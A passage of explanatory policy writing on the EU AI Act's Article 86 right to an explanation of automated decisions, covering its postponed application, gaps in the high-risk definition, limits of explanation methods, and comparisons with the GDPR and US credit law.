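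It is less clear when people can use the right. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Act's general starting date remained August 2026. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the right may have little effect until they apply. Dziennik.pl advises people to rely on the GDPR and on consumer, credit and employment law in the meantime.

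Article 86 also has gaps. A system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the European Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in May 2026. Sixteen arbitration institutions, which administer private alternatives to court cases, warned that the draft could place obligations on the wrong people and obscure who is accountable. *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2026) points out that courts could interpret the right to an explanation narrowly, and that the Act offers little else to people who have suffered harm. They can complain to an authority, but the Act does not require it to investigate or reply.

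SmarterArticles describes a 2026 paper in which three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods for explaining a network's output cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. For example, a method may correctly report that a loan applicant's income lowered her score by 20 points, but this would be true whether or not she would have repaid. SmarterArticles also cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". The reasons people give have the same weakness to some extent, but an applicant can question a loan officer and argue that low income is a poor guide in her case.

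These laws treat automated decisions differently from human ones. The GDPR's special protections apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only when an AI system is involved. American credit law is closer to the single standard that Zerilli and colleagues want. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons on request, whether an employee or a model made the decision.

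A right to an explanation also requires someone who can provide one. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often does not have the evidence it needs. For instance, a lender may buy its credit scores from another company and have no access to the model that produced them.
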